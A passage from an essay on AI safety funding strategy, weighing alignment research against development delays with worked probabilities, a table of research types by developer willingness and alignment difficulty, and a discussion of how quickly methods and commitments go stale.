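A funder deciding between research and delay can start from the table of safety ranges. Suppose that, without a grant, the extra research has a 60% chance of happening, the year's delay has a 20% chance, and the two are independent. In this example, a grant could raise either chance by 10 percentage points.

If the range grows by 10 points a year, either one of the two is enough, so the chance of a safe outcome starts at 68%. Spending the grant on research raises it to 76%, and spending it on delay to 72%. If the range grows by 7 points a year, the developer needs both, and the chance starts at 12%. Research then raises it to 14%, and delay to 18%. So it is better to back whichever is already more likely if alignment is fairly easy, and whichever is less likely if alignment is harder. A funder who thought these two cases equally likely would be indifferent, whatever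 the starting chances were. If the range grows by 3 points a year, neither use of the grant is enough.

In practice, the same money rarely increases both equally, and "research" covers very different projects. The next table gives a rough judgement of how much further work of each kind would help. Low willingness means that developers will accept only a small cost or a short delay.

| Additional work | Low willingness, easy alignment | Low willingness, hard alignment | High willingness, easy alignment | High willingness, hard alignment |
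|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper safeguards | A great deal | Little | Little | Somewhat |
| Deeper theory | Little | Only if developers later become willing | Little | A great deal |
| Evaluations and verification | Somewhat | A great deal if they support a binding rule | Somewhat | A great deal |
| Law and coordination | A great deal | A great deal | Little | Somewhat |

When alignment is easy but developers are reluctant to adopt safeguards, making the safeguards cheaper can increase adoption without anyone having to win a vote. A charity would do the most good by funding safeguards that customers won't notice. But some companies neglect even precautions that cost almost nothing, and only outside pressure will change that.

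If alignment is hard, a slightly cheaper safeguard doesn't help much, because no safeguard yet works on the systems that matter. Developers would have to stop or wait, and making unwilling ones do so would probably require a law or an agreement among rivals. Inspectors could then use verification tools to check compliance. Evaluations alone won't stop a developer that ignores them, but they may persuade a government to act. Carlsmith similarly argues that if automated alignment research fails, the failure may be evidence that the problem is too hard to solve in time, which could help build support for a pause.

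Deeper theory does the most good when developers are willing to wait but don't know how to use the time. They also need evaluations to decide when to stop and when it is safe to continue. If developers are willing to wait and alignment is easy, the world is already in fairly good shape, and the main remaining danger is a mistake that better testing would have caught.

Nobody knows how hard alignment is. Willingness is easier to judge, and it seems to be low, since the delays companies have accepted so far are measured in weeks. That favours work on law and coordination, which help a great deal in both low-willingness columns, and on verification that makes rules enforceable. A researcher's skills can easily outweigh this, however, because a mathematician with a promising idea about alignment may have nothing to contribute to a treaty.

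Some advocates of a pause would give up technical alignment work altogether. Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, thinks this makes sense only for someone highly confident that humanity can't survive without a ban lasting decades. He is right that this is a demanding condition. It corresponds to a range that hardly grows in the table of safety ranges, and anyone who gives the first two rows a reasonable chance should want some people to keep working on alignment.

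### How long technical work keeps

Developers' willingness to use alignment research can change suddenly. After a serious accident, a government might order companies to make their systems safe within months, and only methods that researchers had already developed would be ready in time. Alignment research can therefore be worth doing even while every developer ignores it. Sandberg notes that technologies often spend a long time as "sleeping beauties", known but unused until someone makes the necessary investment. Semaphore systems for long-distance messages are one example.

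An alignment method may not fit the AI systems built three years later. A method with a 30% chance of becoming obsolete each year has only a 34% chance of still being useful after three years. At 10% a year, the chance is 73%. Methods that depend on one way of building AI become obsolete soonest. For example, monitoring a model's written reasoning became less reliable with the new design of OpenAI's Astra. A mathematical result about learning systems in general, or a procedure for giving auditors access to a company, should last longer. A funder can also pay a small team to keep adapting a promising method to new models, which would cost much less than starting again after an accident.

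Willingness to exercise restraint can also fade. Anthropic's commitment to pause lasted less than two and a half years, and Carlsmith warns that a country may abandon an agreement when its leadership changes. Laws, trained inspectors and monitoring equipment on chips can outlast that willingness, but they take years to set up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that democratic societies need time to deliberate and pass laws, and that faster AI development doesn't speed this up. Carlsmith also thinks AI labour will probably help less with politics than with technical research, because restraint depends on the decisions of people and institutions.

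This suggests starting early on whatever takes a long time to build and stays useful, and leaving safeguards for particular models until closer to when developers will need them, by which time AI may be able to do much of the work. The main exception is research on how to check the work of automated researchers. It may become outdated as quickly as other technical research, but people need it before they can safely delegate the rest.
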